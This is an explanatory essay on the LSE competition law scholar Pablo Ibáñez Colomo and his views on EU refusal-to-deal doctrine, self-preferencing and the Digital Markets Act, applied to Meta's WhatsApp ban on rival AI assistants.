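# Pablo Ibáñez Colomo on EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act and AI partnerships

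## Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, his blog and the law he writes about

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo is a professor of law at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who specialises in European Union competition law, the rules that restrain cartels, monopolies and mergers. He has a long-standing interest in telecommunications and digital markets. Most of his writing on digital markets is about search engines, operating systems and online platforms in general, not AI. It is relevant to AI because the EU has no separate competition law for AI. The provisions he analyses also determine when a dominant company must let a rival's AI assistant into its products, what duties apply in advance to the largest platforms, and when an investment in an AI developer counts as a merger.

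He received his doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 2010. His thesis, which won a prize, examined how European regulators responded as television and telecommunications converged. According to LSE, besides holding his chair, he is a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges, joint general editor of the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*, and an ordinary member of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The trade publication Global Competition Review gave him its Academic Excellence Award in 2019. LSE reported in 2022 that the publication had also included him among the 25 scholars in its first survey of leading antitrust academics.

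His books trace how the law changes. *The Shaping of EU Competition Law* (2018) uses a database of cases to examine how the European Commission reacts to court judgments and how far the courts defer to the Commission. *The New EU Competition Law* (2023) describes a break with the consensus of the early 2000s, as enforcement moves from industrial markets to a knowledge-based economy. Supporters of the older consensus distrusted the use of competition law to decide how firms split their profits, whereas Ibáñez Colomo (2024) puts redistribution "front and centre" of the new law. *The New Law of State Aid and Subsidies* came out in April 2026 as the second volume of a planned trilogy. In *COMING SOON* (2025), the post announcing it, he hoped that a monograph on merger control would complete the set.

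### Chillin'Competition

Much of Ibáñez Colomo's thinking appears first on Chillin'Competition, the blog he edits with Alfonso Lamadrid. The blog's archive shows that Nicolas Petit, then a lecturer in Liège, created it in autumn 2009, although a 2016 conference report calls Ibáñez Colomo the founder. Petit set out its purpose in *Why this Blog (and who I am)* (2009), and Lamadrid joined as a guest writer that October. When Petit left five years later, Lamadrid counted 960 posts and 800,000 visits in *On Nicolas Petit leaving Chillin'Competition and on reasons to continue it* (2014), and added that a practitioner like himself should not run the blog alone. Two days later, on 8 October 2014, in *A new kid on the blog* (2014), he introduced Ibáñez Colomo, who had already been writing there for some months, as the new editor and described him as someone "whose ideas often differ from mine".

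The blog publishes outside contributions and disagreement, and readers argue back in the comments. In July 2017, *Corporate funding for antitrust academics can be a problem*, by the Commission official Cyril Ritter, warned about company money in academic research. Ibáñez Colomo replied four days later, agreeing with most of it. He also uses the site to invite papers for his journal, on merger control in April 2024 and on the Digital Markets Act a year later. The editors set up the Rubén Perea Award, for writers under 30, in memory of a young lawyer who died in 2020 just before starting his career. The journal publishes the winning entry and the best of the others. Submissions for the 2027 edition closed on 15 November 2026.

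Research funding is contentious in this field because the companies under investigation can afford to pay for scholarship. In his profile on the blog (2014), Ibáñez Colomo says he does not take on consulting, expert reports, expert testimony or paid-for papers. He names the universities and courses that pay him, and mentions three bottles of white wine from an academy in Trier. In *On companies funding legal research* (2017), he wrote that companies had never funded his research and never would, though he called this an instinct and defended colleagues who choose differently, so long as they do the work well. One reader objected that he was portraying academics as victims of a corporate proxy war and overlooking their own duty to disclose. In *On disclosure and conflicts of interests* (2020), he advised suspicion of any author who denies funding only for "THIS article". The European consumer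 organisation BEUC has since pressed the Commission to require full disclosures from speakers at its events, in *Concerns about lack of transparency in competition policy discourse* (2025).

The policy covers only him. Lamadrid is a practising lawyer, at Garrigues as of June 2023, so it matters which of the two signed a post.

### Four legal instruments

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. An authority can prove a restriction "by object", meaning the agreement is anticompetitive by its nature, or prove that the agreement has restrictive effects. Firms can still defend an agreement if its benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. The boundary between object and effect causes constant litigation. In *When Do Agreements Restrict Competition in EU Competition Law*, Bergqvist complains that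 the case law offers no workable definition of it.

Article 102 prohibits abuse of dominance. A company can lawfully hold great market power, but it may break the law if it uses that power to shut out rivals or exploit customers. Courts and authorities therefore have to distinguish unlawful conduct from what lawyers call competition on the merits, such as winning customers with a better product. Ibáñez Colomo (2014) traced some of the most heated debates in the field to that task.

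The EU Merger Regulation requires firms to notify the Commission of a large "concentration", meaning a merger or acquisition that brings a lasting change of control, and to wait for clearance before completing the deal. The Commission can demand changes or block the deal if it would significantly impede effective competition. Turnover thresholds determine which deals firms must notify to the Commission. National authorities review many of the smaller ones, and Article 22 of the Regulation lets them ask the Commission to take over a case.

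The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, imposes a fixed list of duties on "gatekeepers", firms that the Commission designates because many other businesses depend on their services, such as search engines or operating systems. The Commission does not have to show that a gatekeeper's conduct harmed competition, only that the firm broke a duty. It adopted its first non-compliance decisions, against Apple and Meta, in April 2025.

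The Commission alone enforces the DMA, but it shares enforcement of Articles 101 and 102 with national competition authorities and national courts under a regulation that took effect in 2004. Firms can challenge any Commission decision before the General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National judges can also send the Court of Justice questions about what EU law means, and many of the rulings Ibáñez Colomo discusses began that way.

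### Categories, context and effects

Words like "abuse" and "restriction of competition" give little guidance on their own. Courts give them content by sorting conduct into categories, and the category determines what an authority has to prove. In *The Categorisation of Practices in EU Competition Law* (2025), Ibáñez Colomo adopts the Commission official and scholar Wouter Wils's observation that all human thinking uses categories, so nobody can administer law without them, and what matters is whether they are sound. The paper then covers the main ways of characterising conduct and the techniques the Court of Justice has used to define and refine its categories.

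For example, a dominant firm that sells below its average variable cost loses money on each sale, and the Court sees no plausible reason for doing so except to drive out a rival. An authority can therefore prohibit the practice without proving its effects. The Commission's 2024 draft guidelines on Article 102, which Ibáñez Colomo examined in *On the Article 102 TFEU Guidelines (I)* (2024), included a category of "naked restrictions". He prefers "abuse by object", the counterpart of the Article 101 term, and argued in early 2026 that the Court itself had created that category.

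Refusals to deal are at the other end, where an authority has sometimes also had to prove that rivals cannot compete without the asset they want. Ibáñez Colomo (2019), in *Legal Tests in EU Competition Law*, argued that the nature of the remedy explains when this condition, known as indispensability, applies. The Court's *Android Auto* judgment of 2025 has since narrowed the condition's scope.

He thinks an agreement's form is a poor guide to how it should be classified. For example, two competitors may agree that one will stop making a product and buy it from the other. In form that is an agreement not to compete, yet the Commission has never treated such specialisation as restrictive by object, because it can cut costs through larger-scale production. He collected similar examples in *AG Rantos in Case C-331/21, AdC v EDP* (2023), and found the same approach in three football judgments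 of 2026. One concerned a "no-poach" clause and another a rule that looked like price-fixing. He wrote in *The hack-trick of football judgments and Article 101(1) TFEU (I)* (2026) that the Court examined the content, aims and context of each arrangement instead of condemning it on its face.

Ibáñez Colomo disagrees with some commentators who say that considering so much context turns the object test into an effects test. He thinks the object test concerns why the parties made the agreement, while the effects test concerns what it did or could do to the market. His example, in *Thoughts on Case C-2/24 P, Teva* (2025), is a pay-for-delay settlement, in which a pharmaceutical company induces a maker of cheaper generic drugs to stay out of its market. A court can study the incentives in such a deal to learn its purpose, without measuring what happened to competition afterwards. The distinction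 is sound, but he concedes that analysing an agreement in context can take much longer than analysing its form.

Where an authority does have to prove effects, he wants the term to have a definite meaning. Ibáñez Colomo (2024) proposed that a practice has anticompetitive effects when it weakens rivals' ability or incentive to compete so much that the dominant firm faces less competitive pressure. A rival's lost sales would not be enough under that definition. The share of the market that a practice covers also matters. He cites two cases in which dominant firms' practices covered about 40% of the market, which was enough for the EU courts to find an abuse. He contrasts them with an old American case in which a company leased salt-dispensing machines on condition that customers also bought its salt. Salt has so many producers and uses that the condition could never have shut rivals out.

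### The "Ordoliberal compact" and its critics

All of this depends on an authority that can do careful analysis and courts that will check it. Ibáñez Colomo argued for that arrangement in a March 2025 keynote in Mannheim honouring the German competition scholar Heike Schweitzer. Ordoliberalism, the tradition she continued, began with lawyers and economists in Freiburg in the 1930s. They held that unchecked power, private or public, endangers freedom, and that the state should protect a competitive order through law. His summary of the speech, *Towards the end of the Ordoliberal compact in EU competition law?* (2025), describes the "compact" as an approach to policy built on an independent authority that the law constrains and the courts review. He credits this approach with the success of European competition policy since the 1950s, and thinks opinion is turning against both its technocratic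 side and its legal limits.

His editorial *Law and technocracy to protect democracy* (2025) extends the argument to politics. He observes that illiberal governments tend to begin by disregarding law and ignoring experts. He thinks a competition authority that sets aside law or expertise for the sake of speed or effectiveness will make worse policy, and he expects this to backfire in the long run. A reader, Becket McGrath, cited the British government's removal of the chair of the UK competition authority earlier that year as an example.

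The opposing camp shares the worry about private power. Cseres (2026), in *Non-Majoritarian Regulators in Democratic Systems*, argues that competition authorities have retreated into "technocratic silos", where they deal mainly with businesses and courts and pay too little attention to inequality, sustainability or the public. She thinks judicial review cannot make up for this, because judges check whether an authority acted lawfully and followed proper procedure, but not usually whether its decisions serve democratic values. She would keep the authorities independent but give consumer and other public-interest groups a permanent role, for instance through complaints that an authority must answer within a fixed time.

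*Limited Politicisation*, an article in the same journal, questions whether the technocratic ideal was ever realistic. Economic analysis can often support either permitting or prohibiting the same conduct, so experts are already making contestable choices. A regulator that shuts out social conflict may also provoke a stronger backlash later. Verfassungsblog's *Democracy or Domination* (2025) goes further, calling on competition scholars to spell out which democratic values the law should pursue. Tim Cowen, commenting on the keynote, called the current law too narrow for an economy in which people shop through their phones. He proposed connecting it with privacy, media plurality and free speech while building on the ordoliberal tradition.

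Ibáñez Colomo answers that leaving the compact may weaken authorities against the powerful actors his critics have in mind. The keynote summary doesn't explain why, but his 2020 post on disclosure offers a reason. Companies promote ideas that suit them, including sweeping reforms that would hurt a competitor. If an authority acts on such ideas before other experts have tested them, whoever has the best access to officials and the press gains the advantage. Cseres lends this some support, reporting that public consultations tend to favour well-organised interests. But her point about the courts still holds. A judge can annul a badly reasoned decision but is in a weak position to correct an authority that spends years on the wrong cases.

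The two sides are closer on procedure than their language suggests. Ibáñez Colomo wants authorities to design remedies in the open and to consult the firms that a remedy is meant to help. Cseres accepts that an authority with an economic mandate cannot openly weigh political values without risking its legitimacy.

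## When a dominant platform must let rivals in: self-preferencing, refusal to deal and AI assistants

How far an authority should go matters most when a dominant firm owns something its rivals want to use. By April 2019, "self-preferencing" had become a popular word among regulators for a firm favouring its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. The Dutch authority was investigating whether Apple favoured its own app, and the Italian authority had just opened a case against Amazon. That month, Ibáñez Colomo worried in a Chillin'Competition post, *Self-Preferencing* (2019), that the word would let authorities investigate almost anything a large platform did. He expanded the post into an article a year later.

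### Self-preferencing and its limits

He started from the premise that favouring an affiliate is normally competition on the merits. Supermarkets do it with their own brands. Filtrona, a supplier of cigarette filters, challenged a decision by Tabacalera, then Spain's tobacco monopoly, to favour its own affiliate for filters, but the Commission saw nothing abnormal in Tabacalera's decision. The Commission's merger guidelines also treat such favouring as an expected result when a company merges with a supplier or customer, and as a problem only in some circumstances. He argued that anyone who thinks self-preferencing is bad in itself has to think the same of vertical integration, where one company runs several stages of a business.

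He also objected that the label covers conduct that the law treats differently. A firm favours its own product both when it makes customers take a second product with the first (tying) and when it refuses to supply a rival. The law presumes that tying is abusive, but in a refusal to supply, an authority has had to prove that what the firm withheld was indispensable. In a margin squeeze, a dominant supplier leaves too little room between its wholesale and retail prices for rivals to make a profit, and an authority must prove anticompetitive effects. When the Commission decided in 2017 that Google had abused its dominance by favouring its own comparison shopping service, it cited cases of all three kinds without saying which test it was applying.

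The remedies differ as well. In *Van den Bergh Foods*, an ice cream maker lent shops freezers on condition that they stock only its products, and it could end the abuse by no longer enforcing the condition. In other cases, an authority would have to redesign a product or change how a company makes its money. Ibáñez Colomo argued in 2020 that the indispensability requirement keeps authorities out of that error-prone work in most cases, so anyone who wants to drop it should explain why. He accepted that there might be good reasons to drop it, but he doubted that an effects test alone could keep authorities out if any competitive disadvantage counted as an effect, because every complaint about self-preferencing alleges a disadvantage.

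Google had shown its own shopping results in prominent boxes at the top of its general results page, while its algorithms pushed rival comparison services down the list. In September 2024, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), but largely accepted Ibáñez Colomo's first premise. It held that a dominant firm that treats its own products better does not, as a general rule, depart from competition on the merits. Google's conduct did depart from it because shopping services depended on Google's traffic, users concentrated on the top results, and rivals had no effective way to replace the visits they lost.

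Google lost on indispensability because the Court held that the condition does not apply when a firm gives access on discriminatory terms. Linklaters' *Roadblocks* counts this ruling among several that could sharply limit the doctrine for digital platforms. The Court reasoned that ordering a firm to improve its terms of access intrudes less on its freedom than ordering it to open something it had kept to itself. Ibáñez Colomo had asked for this kind of justification, but it deals better with property rights than with the practical difficulty. Google still had to change its results page, and its rivals were still disputing the changes years later.

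Some critics would keep self-preferencing as a category but fix its definition. The economist Peter Ormosi (2023) finds the usual definition too narrow, because a platform can also profit from favouring someone else's product. The hotel comparison site Trivago gave more weight to advertisers that paid it more per click, and in about two-thirds of its listings a more expensive room took the top position over a cheaper one. Ormosi also finds the definition too broad, because a platform that ranks its own product above a worse one may be helping consumers. The Trivago example is awkward for Ibáñez Colomo because it doesn't fit well under either tying or refusal to deal. Still, *Self-Preferencing: The Zelig of Competition Policy in Digital Markets*, a 2026 article, supports his view that the term is a catch-all for practices the law already covers.

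Marcos Araujo Boyd, commenting on the 2020 article, suggested a narrower category for markets where a firm's position resembles a monopoly granted by the state, as in telecommunications. Ibáñez Colomo thought they largely agreed, and replied that indispensability could help identify those markets. The DMA, which came later, instead bans self-preferencing in rankings outright.

### *Magill* and *Bronner*

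The older law on refusals to deal comes mainly from two media cases. In *Magill*, the broadcasters RTE, BBC and ITV licensed their daily programme listings to newspapers free of charge, but refused to license listings for weekly guides, which they published themselves. Magill, an Irish publisher, wanted to sell a single weekly guide covering all the channels. The Court found an abuse in 1995 because nobody else could supply the information, viewers wanted such a guide, and the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse.

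Three years later Oscar Bronner, the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, fared worse. He wanted Mediaprint, a much larger newspaper group, to include his paper in its home-delivery network in return for payment. The Court set three conditions for a refusal to be unlawful, which Macfarlanes' *Old economy old rules* describes as a deliberately high bar. The refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, Mediaprint had to lack an objective justification, and the network had to be indispensable. The network was not indispensable, because Bronner could still sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks, even though those channels were less convenient. It also didn't matter that his own circulation was too small to pay for a second network.

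In *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (II)* (2025), Ibáñez Colomo gives two reasons for making a duty to deal so hard to establish. Such a duty interferes with a firm's property and its freedom to choose its contracts, so the courts should impose one only in exceptional circumstances. It may also weaken the incentive to invest and innovate, because a company that expects to share whatever it builds has less reason to build it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. The older cases assume that society gains more in the long run from that investment than from giving rivals immediate access.

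### What *Android Auto* changed

In 2018 the energy company Enel X Italia launched JuicePass, an app that helps drivers find and reserve charging points for electric cars. Enel X asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google had built templates only for media and messaging apps, and it refused to build one for charging. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). Tero Louko, a Google lawyer who worked on the case, later commented on the blog that electric cars made up 0.04% of cars in Italy at the time, and that the template took almost a year to develop.

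Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice what indispensability means when an app like JuicePass is already on sale without access to the platform. As Ibáñez Colomo recounts in *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (I)* (2025), the Court reformulated the question instead of answering it, and asked whether a refusal can be abusive even though the platform is not indispensable and would only make the app more attractive.

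The Court answered yes, provided that the dominant firm did not develop the platform solely for its own business. Under the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the firm can still refuse if building a new template would be technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it must build one within a reasonable time, and can ask for payment where appropriate. The Italian court then confirmed the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *Italy the administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

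Ibáñez Colomo thinks *Android Auto* departs from the logic of *Magill*, because indispensability no longer protects investment in every case where an authority forces a firm to deal. He also thinks the judgment greatly reduces the role of the indispensability condition by changing what "own use" means. In *Magill*, the Court asked whether the broadcasters had kept weekly listings for themselves, and their free licences for daily listings made no difference. After *Android Auto*, a firm that opens its asset for one use can no longer demand proof of indispensability for another. On this reading, a company that opens its phone operating system to most apps but keeps the payment function for itself loses the protection of the indispensability test. He concludes in his 2026 article, *How Android Auto Reshapes the Law of Refusal to Deal*, that the old doctrines now matter only for a "fully closed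 system".

To show how much has changed, Ibáñez Colomo applied the new approach to *Bronner*. Mediaprint was already printing and distributing another company's newspaper, *Wirtschaftsblatt*, so it had not kept its network solely for its own business. Bronner would therefore not have had to prove indispensability. The case would instead have been about anticompetitive effects, which Bronner might still have failed to show.

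Third, he claims that the judgment can require a firm to redesign its product as well as share it, and that this turns a platform into a "cooperative venture" between its owner and the firms that want to use it. One reader thought this was overstated, because Google only had to add a template like those it already had, and the EU courts had expected technical adjustments from dominant firms before. Ibáñez Colomo replied that he was not taking a view on what the law should be. Louko, who is an interested party, supports him on the facts, saying that Google had to rework the architecture of Android Auto and run extensive user tests.

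Luc Peeperkorn, a former Commission official, rejects the second claim. In the comments on *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026), he argues that two telecommunications judgments, *TeliaSonera* and *Slovak Telekom*, had already confined *Bronner* to first-time refusals. He also distinguishes the facts, since *Wirtschaftsblatt* bought printing and distribution from Mediaprint as a package, whereas Bronner wanted home delivery alone. More fundamentally, he thinks companies invest in digital platforms because they expect outsiders to use them, so a duty to stay open does not undermine the reason for investing. This is a good answer for a platform like Android, which depends on outside apps, but it is less convincing for one that has opened to two types of app and is still deciding about the rest. When a reader asked whether firms might now keep new platforms completely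 closed, Ibáñez Colomo thought such an effect would be hard to detect.

Commentators disagree on how far the new rule extends. Ibáñez Colomo sees nothing in the rule that limits it to digital platforms, while *Landmark judgment in refusal to deal doctrine*, an article in *European Papers*, argues that it should apply only to them. Stylianou (2026), in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, suspects that the Court moved "too far too fast". In the *Lukoil* judgment of late 2025, the Court let the owner of infrastructure built with public money rely on the old test if it had bought the infrastructure at a competitive price. Ibáñez Colomo concluded that the doctrine is shrinking in digital markets and growing in public utilities.

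Indispensability is no longer required in most platform cases, so proof of effects becomes the main filter. Without that filter, Ibáñez Colomo warns in *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (III)* (2025), product design could go from almost always lawful to almost always unlawful. The Court insisted on "tangible evidence" and held that any doubt must benefit the dominant firm. After the Court's separate judgment on Google's Android system in July 2026, he added in *Article 102 TFEU and the Android judgment (I)* (2026) that the effects must be attributable to the firm's conduct. He expects years of argument about how to prove that.

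He also reports that Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the Court, and Mariya Serafimova made the case for the change, arguing that indispensability may set too high a bar in dynamic industries. He accepts that they may well be right. An app like JuicePass, for example, can stay on sale without dashboard access and still lose drivers to a competitor that has it.

### Meta, WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

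The WhatsApp case tests these ideas on AI. Until early 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. The assistants connected through the WhatsApp for Business API, the interface companies use to exchange messages with customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. The ban applied from 15 January 2026 to assistants already using the interface.

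Italy's competition authority acted before the Commission. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was tying Meta AI to WhatsApp. On 25 November it added the new terms to the case and began proceedings for interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious and irreparable harm. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms. The Commission opened its own investigation that month, after complaints from Poke's developer, from the French start-up Agentik and from a Spanish rival, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

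In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. It then offered a free month in May, Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), WhatsApp appeared to be dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe, the fee amounted in practice to another ban, and smaller assistants could lose their chance to challenge the large ones before the investigation ended. The order was only the second of its kind since the current procedural rules took effect in 2004.

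Meta called the order "regulatory overreach". It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

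Ibáñez Colomo did not discuss the case on Chillin'Competition between September 2025 and July 2026. The conclusions about how the two tests apply to it are therefore inferences from the law he describes and are not his own.

Most of the assistants would probably fail the *Bronner* test. ChatGPT reaches people through its own app and website, which count as alternatives even if they are less convenient. Poke has a better argument because it works inside messaging apps, but its developer would have to show that no other messaging service would do. The answer is less clear because Meta withdrew access it had already given. On Peeperkorn's reading of the telecommunications cases, *Bronner* would not have applied even before *Android Auto*. But Ibáñez Colomo pointed out in 2019 that the Court had required indispensability in *Commercial Solvents*, where a chemicals maker cut off an existing customer.

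The *Android Auto* test is much easier for the assistants to meet, because Meta built the interface for other companies to use and not solely for its own business. In *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, escadas, a contributor to Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, considers this enough to make the ban a likely infringement. Meta could reply that it opened the interface for customer service and never for chatbots. Such an argument could have helped under *Magill*, but if Ibáñez Colomo is right about the new test, opening the interface for one purpose is enough. The Commission seems to take a similar view, since it described the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

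The law firm Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable" or merely attractive. That seems to conflict with *Android Auto*, in which the Court held that a refusal can be abusive even when access would only make an app more attractive. Whether the assistants need WhatsApp may still matter under either test, because if they can do well without it, it will be harder to prove that the ban harmed competition. Meta argued that they did not need access, but the Commission rejected this in the full decision it published in October 2026, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

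So far the Commission has only had to show an infringement at first sight. For a final decision it will need firmer evidence, such as how many users the assistants gained through WhatsApp and whether those users followed them elsewhere. Ibáñez Colomo's definition of effects would make the case harder to prove, because the Commission would have to show that Meta AI faced less competitive pressure. Lost sales at Luzia or Poke would not prove that, since strong competition from ChatGPT outside WhatsApp might be enough to keep up the pressure.

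The fee could become the hardest issue. *Android Auto* allows a dominant firm to ask for payment in some circumstances, so Meta has a point in objecting to permanent free access. Free access is easier to defend as a temporary measure, because it restores the terms Meta had chosen. In March 2025, Ibáñez Colomo had listed the price of access among the questions that courts would face more often after the judgment.

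The General Court could decide Meta's appeal on urgency alone, without settling any of this. Steptoe recalls that when the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the EU courts suspended them within months because they had serious doubts about the legal basis and did not think the harm was irreparable.

### Access for firms that do not compete

Meta AI competes directly with ChatGPT and Poke. In *Android Auto*, it was less obvious that the two sides competed, since Enel offered a charging app and Google offered Google Maps. The Court assumed that they did, if only in a hypothetical market. In *The next frontier*, his January 2026 post, Ibáñez Colomo asked what would happen if they did not. As he reads the case law, Article 102 gives no basis for forcing a dominant firm to deal with a non-competitor. He calls a refusal to deal with a non-competitor exploitative,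 because any harm would fall on customers and no rival would be shut out.

Ibáñez Colomo can see how the Court might extend the law to cover such a refusal. A claimant could argue that the refusal deprives consumers of a useful function without good reason. If the platform already admits a similar product, the claimant could add that it is discriminating. He would not be surprised by such a change, but he notes a strong objection. Firms would have to deal with almost anyone unless they had a technical reason to refuse, and claimants could avoid proving that a refusal excludes competitors.

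He does not apply the idea to AI, but it would matter to developers of specialised tools. Suppose a company makes a speech-therapy assistant and wants to offer it on a messaging platform whose owner has no similar product and no plans to make one. Under current law, the company might try to show that the owner is a potential competitor, which may be easier if the owner already runs a general-purpose assistant. If that failed, the company would have no claim under Article 102. With the extension, it could win access by showing that the platform's users were missing something valuable.

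## The Digital Markets Act compared with competition law, and what follows for AI

The developer of such a tool would have a stronger claim if it wanted to use features of a phone's operating system rather than those of a messaging app. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google and Apple to give outside developers access, free of charge, to the same Android and iOS features that their own services use. The developer can rely on this duty even if it is not a competitor.

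### Gatekeepers and their duties

The DMA covers ten types of core platform service: online intermediation (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain size thresholds. The company needs either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. The service needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

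A company above these thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate one below them after a market investigation. The Commission used its discretion to leave out Microsoft's Edge browser and Bing search engine, according to CEPA's *Will Europe’s DMA Promote Gatekeeper Competition?* By April 2026, it had designated seven companies for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

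A designated company has six months to comply with the duties in Articles 5 to 7. Some only forbid conduct, such as combining a person's data from different services without consent. Others require engineering work, such as letting rival messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp. Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing in rankings.

In *Google Shopping*, the Commission had to prove an abuse of dominance. Under Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it only has to show that Google ranks its own services more favourably than rivals'. Google cannot defend itself by proving that consumers gain, because the DMA allows exceptions only on narrow grounds such as public health and public security. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

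### From the draft to the final text

Ibáñez Colomo (2021), in *The draft digital markets act*, compared the Commission's proposal with competition law and with EU telecoms regulation. As he put it in his summary on the blog, the proposal placed a gatekeeper in roughly the position of a company that has already lost an Article 102 case. It has to change its conduct, although nobody has examined what that conduct did in its particular market. Telecoms regulation looks like a closer precedent, but he found that it differs from the DMA more than people assume:

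| | Article 102 | EU telecoms rules | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers intervention | A dominant firm's abuse | A market that is structurally unsuited to competition | Designation as a gatekeeper |
| Who has to make the case | The authority | The national regulator | The gatekeeper, which must show that it complies |
| How long it lasts | Until the infringement ends | Until competition law alone is enough | As long as the designation |

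Ibáñez Colomo concluded that the Commission would have substantial leeway over which firms to regulate and what to demand of them. The draft used concepts such as "gatekeeper", "fairness" and "contestability" (how easily newcomers can challenge an established firm) that were meant to be independent of competition law. Decades of judgments on dominance and abuse would therefore do little to constrain the Commission, and he could not see what else would.

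Most of these criticisms also apply to the final text. It does not restore case-by-case analysis, it still requires gatekeepers to demonstrate compliance, and it has no expiry date. *The Digital Markets Act: How Does it Compare with Competition Law?* (2022) similarly describes the Act as a closed list of prescriptive duties, although it inherits competition law's "DNA".

His point about leeway is weaker for designation than for the duties themselves. Numerical thresholds settle most designations, and the Commission can also remove one, as it did for Facebook Marketplace in April 2025. He also suspected that the draft's design would discourage companies from going to court, but ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its designation and lost in the General Court in 2024, and Apple has appealed against its fine.

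### Can the DMA deliver?

In the first part of *Will the DMA deliver on its promises?* (2021), written while the law was still going through Parliament, Ibáñez Colomo identified three aims behind its list of duties. One is to stop a company from using its power in one market to take over a second market. Another is to shift profits from gatekeepers to the firms around them, for instance by letting users install apps from outside the official store. He thought these two aims were achievable, since utilities regulators have done such things for decades, but noted that people disagree about whether they are desirable.

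The remaining aim is to create competition where a gatekeeper is strongest, as in search, and he considered this close to impossible. A market with extreme returns to scale will tend towards one or two large firms whatever the law requires. An authority can slow this down, for example by banning exclusivity deals. But he wrote that effective competition in such a market "will come from technological and economic change, not from regulation".

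Tim Cowen, a barrister who has acted for several technology companies, disagreed in the comments. He blamed the concentration of digital markets on weak enforcement, saying that authorities had long had the power to act early. He predicted that the DMA would fail too if nobody enforced it. Another reader quoted the impact assessment in which the Commission admitted that, for some of the prohibited practices, no decision or judgment had confirmed any effect on the market.

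Two days later, in the second part, Ibáñez Colomo questioned the belief that gatekeepers would simply comply once the duties were law. He called this the "Paulo Coelho School of Regulation", after the novelist's line that the universe helps those who want something enough. He thought some duties in Article 6 were harder to administer than anything in the EU's 179-page telecoms code. New Zealand once hoped that competition law and the courts would be enough to open its telephone network, but was soon disappointed. He also expected endless complaints, because the duties are vague, the law doesn't define when a gatekeeper has done enough, and the firms that benefit can always ask for more.

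He was right that the duties would take a lot of work to apply. By April 2026 the Commission had opened four proceedings to spell out what a duty requires and seven investigations into non-compliance. Two of the seven investigations had ended in fines and one in changes by Apple, and four were still open. The lack of a benchmark is also still a problem. CERRE's *DMA@2 Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring which duties work for which services, so that the Commission can concentrate on the duties that work and reconsider any that do more harm than good.

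Wide leeway can also lead to less enforcement. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters counts 37% fewer formal enforcement decisions after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, even though overall activity rose by 18%. The Commission's review nevertheless reports gains. Smaller browsers attracted more users once phones began offering a choice of browser, and more than 40 companies used new data-transfer tools. These gains mostly concern the two aims Ibáñez Colomo considered achievable. They do not show that search or mobile operating systems have become competitive, though two years would be a short time for that to happen.

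His later comments on DMA enforcement are brief. In his April 2025 call for papers, the week of the decisions against Apple and Meta, he wrote that the regime "may be entering a fascinating new era" and invited work on judicial review and on how the DMA interacts with competition law.

### The case for speed

Supporters of the DMA mostly compare it with the competition cases that preceded it. *The Metrics of the DMA's Success* (2025) argues that litigation slowed those cases and that, even when authorities won, the remedies did not restore competition. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) says case-by-case enforcement can take a decade to produce a remedy. The usual example is *Google Shopping*, which the Commission opened in 2010, 14 years before the final judgment.

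The Commission adds that achieving the same results through individual cases would have cost companies more, and that gatekeepers now face one rulebook instead of up to 27 national ones. Some scholars consider the DMA's procedures, which make the Commission the central enforcer for the whole EU, as important an innovation as the duties it imposes.

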